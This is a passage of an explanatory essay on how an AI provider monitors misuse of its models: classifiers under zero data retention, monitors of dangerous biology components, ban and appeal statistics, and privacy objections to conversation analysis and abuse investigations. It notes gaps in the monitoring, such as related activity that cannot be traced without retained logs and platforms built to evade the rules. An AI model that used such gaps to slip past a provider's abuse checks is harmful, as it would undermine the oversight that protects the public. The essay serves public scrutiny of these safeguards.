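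Checks that run during an exchange still work under zero retention, and in this case the classifier blocked all the original requests. But the provider can't go back and find related activity that looked harmless at the time. After this and four other biology cases, Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biological abilities requires evidence about who the customer is and some retention of data, as well as classifiers.

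There are options between keeping everything and keeping nothing. The provider could store only counts, or a list of the dangerous components an account has received, as in Isak and Dressman's monitor. Or the customer could keep the logs and hand over the relevant part if the provider raises a concern. That works for an honest business whose users are misbehaving, but a platform built to evade the rules would not cooperate.

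### Bans and appeals

Anthropic reversed 0.4% of the 11.4 million bans it made in the first half of 2026. The true share of mistaken bans can hardly be lower than that, and it could be much higher. About 10.6% of appeals succeeded, and if the people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned at the same rate, about 1.2 million bans were mistakes. That estimate is probably too high, because an innocent person has more reason to appeal than someone running many fake accounts. It could be too low only if reviewers reject a lot of valid appeals.

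These figures are also almost no use for judging the accuracy of careful investigations. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It may have banned others, but even if all 832 bans had been mistakes and had fallen within that half-year, they would have made up 0.007% of the total. To judge the investigations, outsiders would need appeal results broken down by the reason for the ban.

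Stored conversations can help a customer appeal a ban. If a classifier wrongly flagged a security question, the customer can point to the rest of the conversation, if it still exists. With only a score on file, the reviewer would have to rely on the same classifier that made the mistake.

### The privacy objection

Searching for a few abusers mostly means searching the conversations of innocent people, many of whom tell a chatbot things they would tell hardly anyone else. If a model reads the conversations, staff see less of them, but the company still learns what its customers are doing and may find new uses for the records. Tamkin and colleagues accept that some users may find Clio invasive, and point out that a summary can reveal something sensitive about a whole community without identifying anyone in it.

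Anthropic replies that it restricts who can see the results, collects only the data the task needs, and keeps it for a limited time. Clio doesn't support analysis by geography, and the company doesn't automatically ban anyone based on a cluster. Anthropic also consulted civil society groups and published Clio's design.

This defense is reasonable when Clio is used to study how people use Claude. It is weaker for abuse investigations, where staff can trace results to accounts and two of the four privacy layers are off. Customers then have to trust Anthropic to follow its own access rules and cannot check whether it does.

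The biology cases show the risk to people who may have done nothing dangerous. Anthropic says it doesn't claim the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names and institutions because identifying them could endanger them. But it shared its findings from the chikungunya case with government authorities. There is a strong argument for telling someone, since the scientists were using a service that broke Anthropic's rules on access and their research could have been dangerous. Still, a researcher who only wanted help with a grant application could come to a foreign government's attention this way.

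Anthropic could answer part of the objection by publishing how many customers' conversations its staff read during investigations and how many of those customers turned out to be innocent, neither of which is in its September report.
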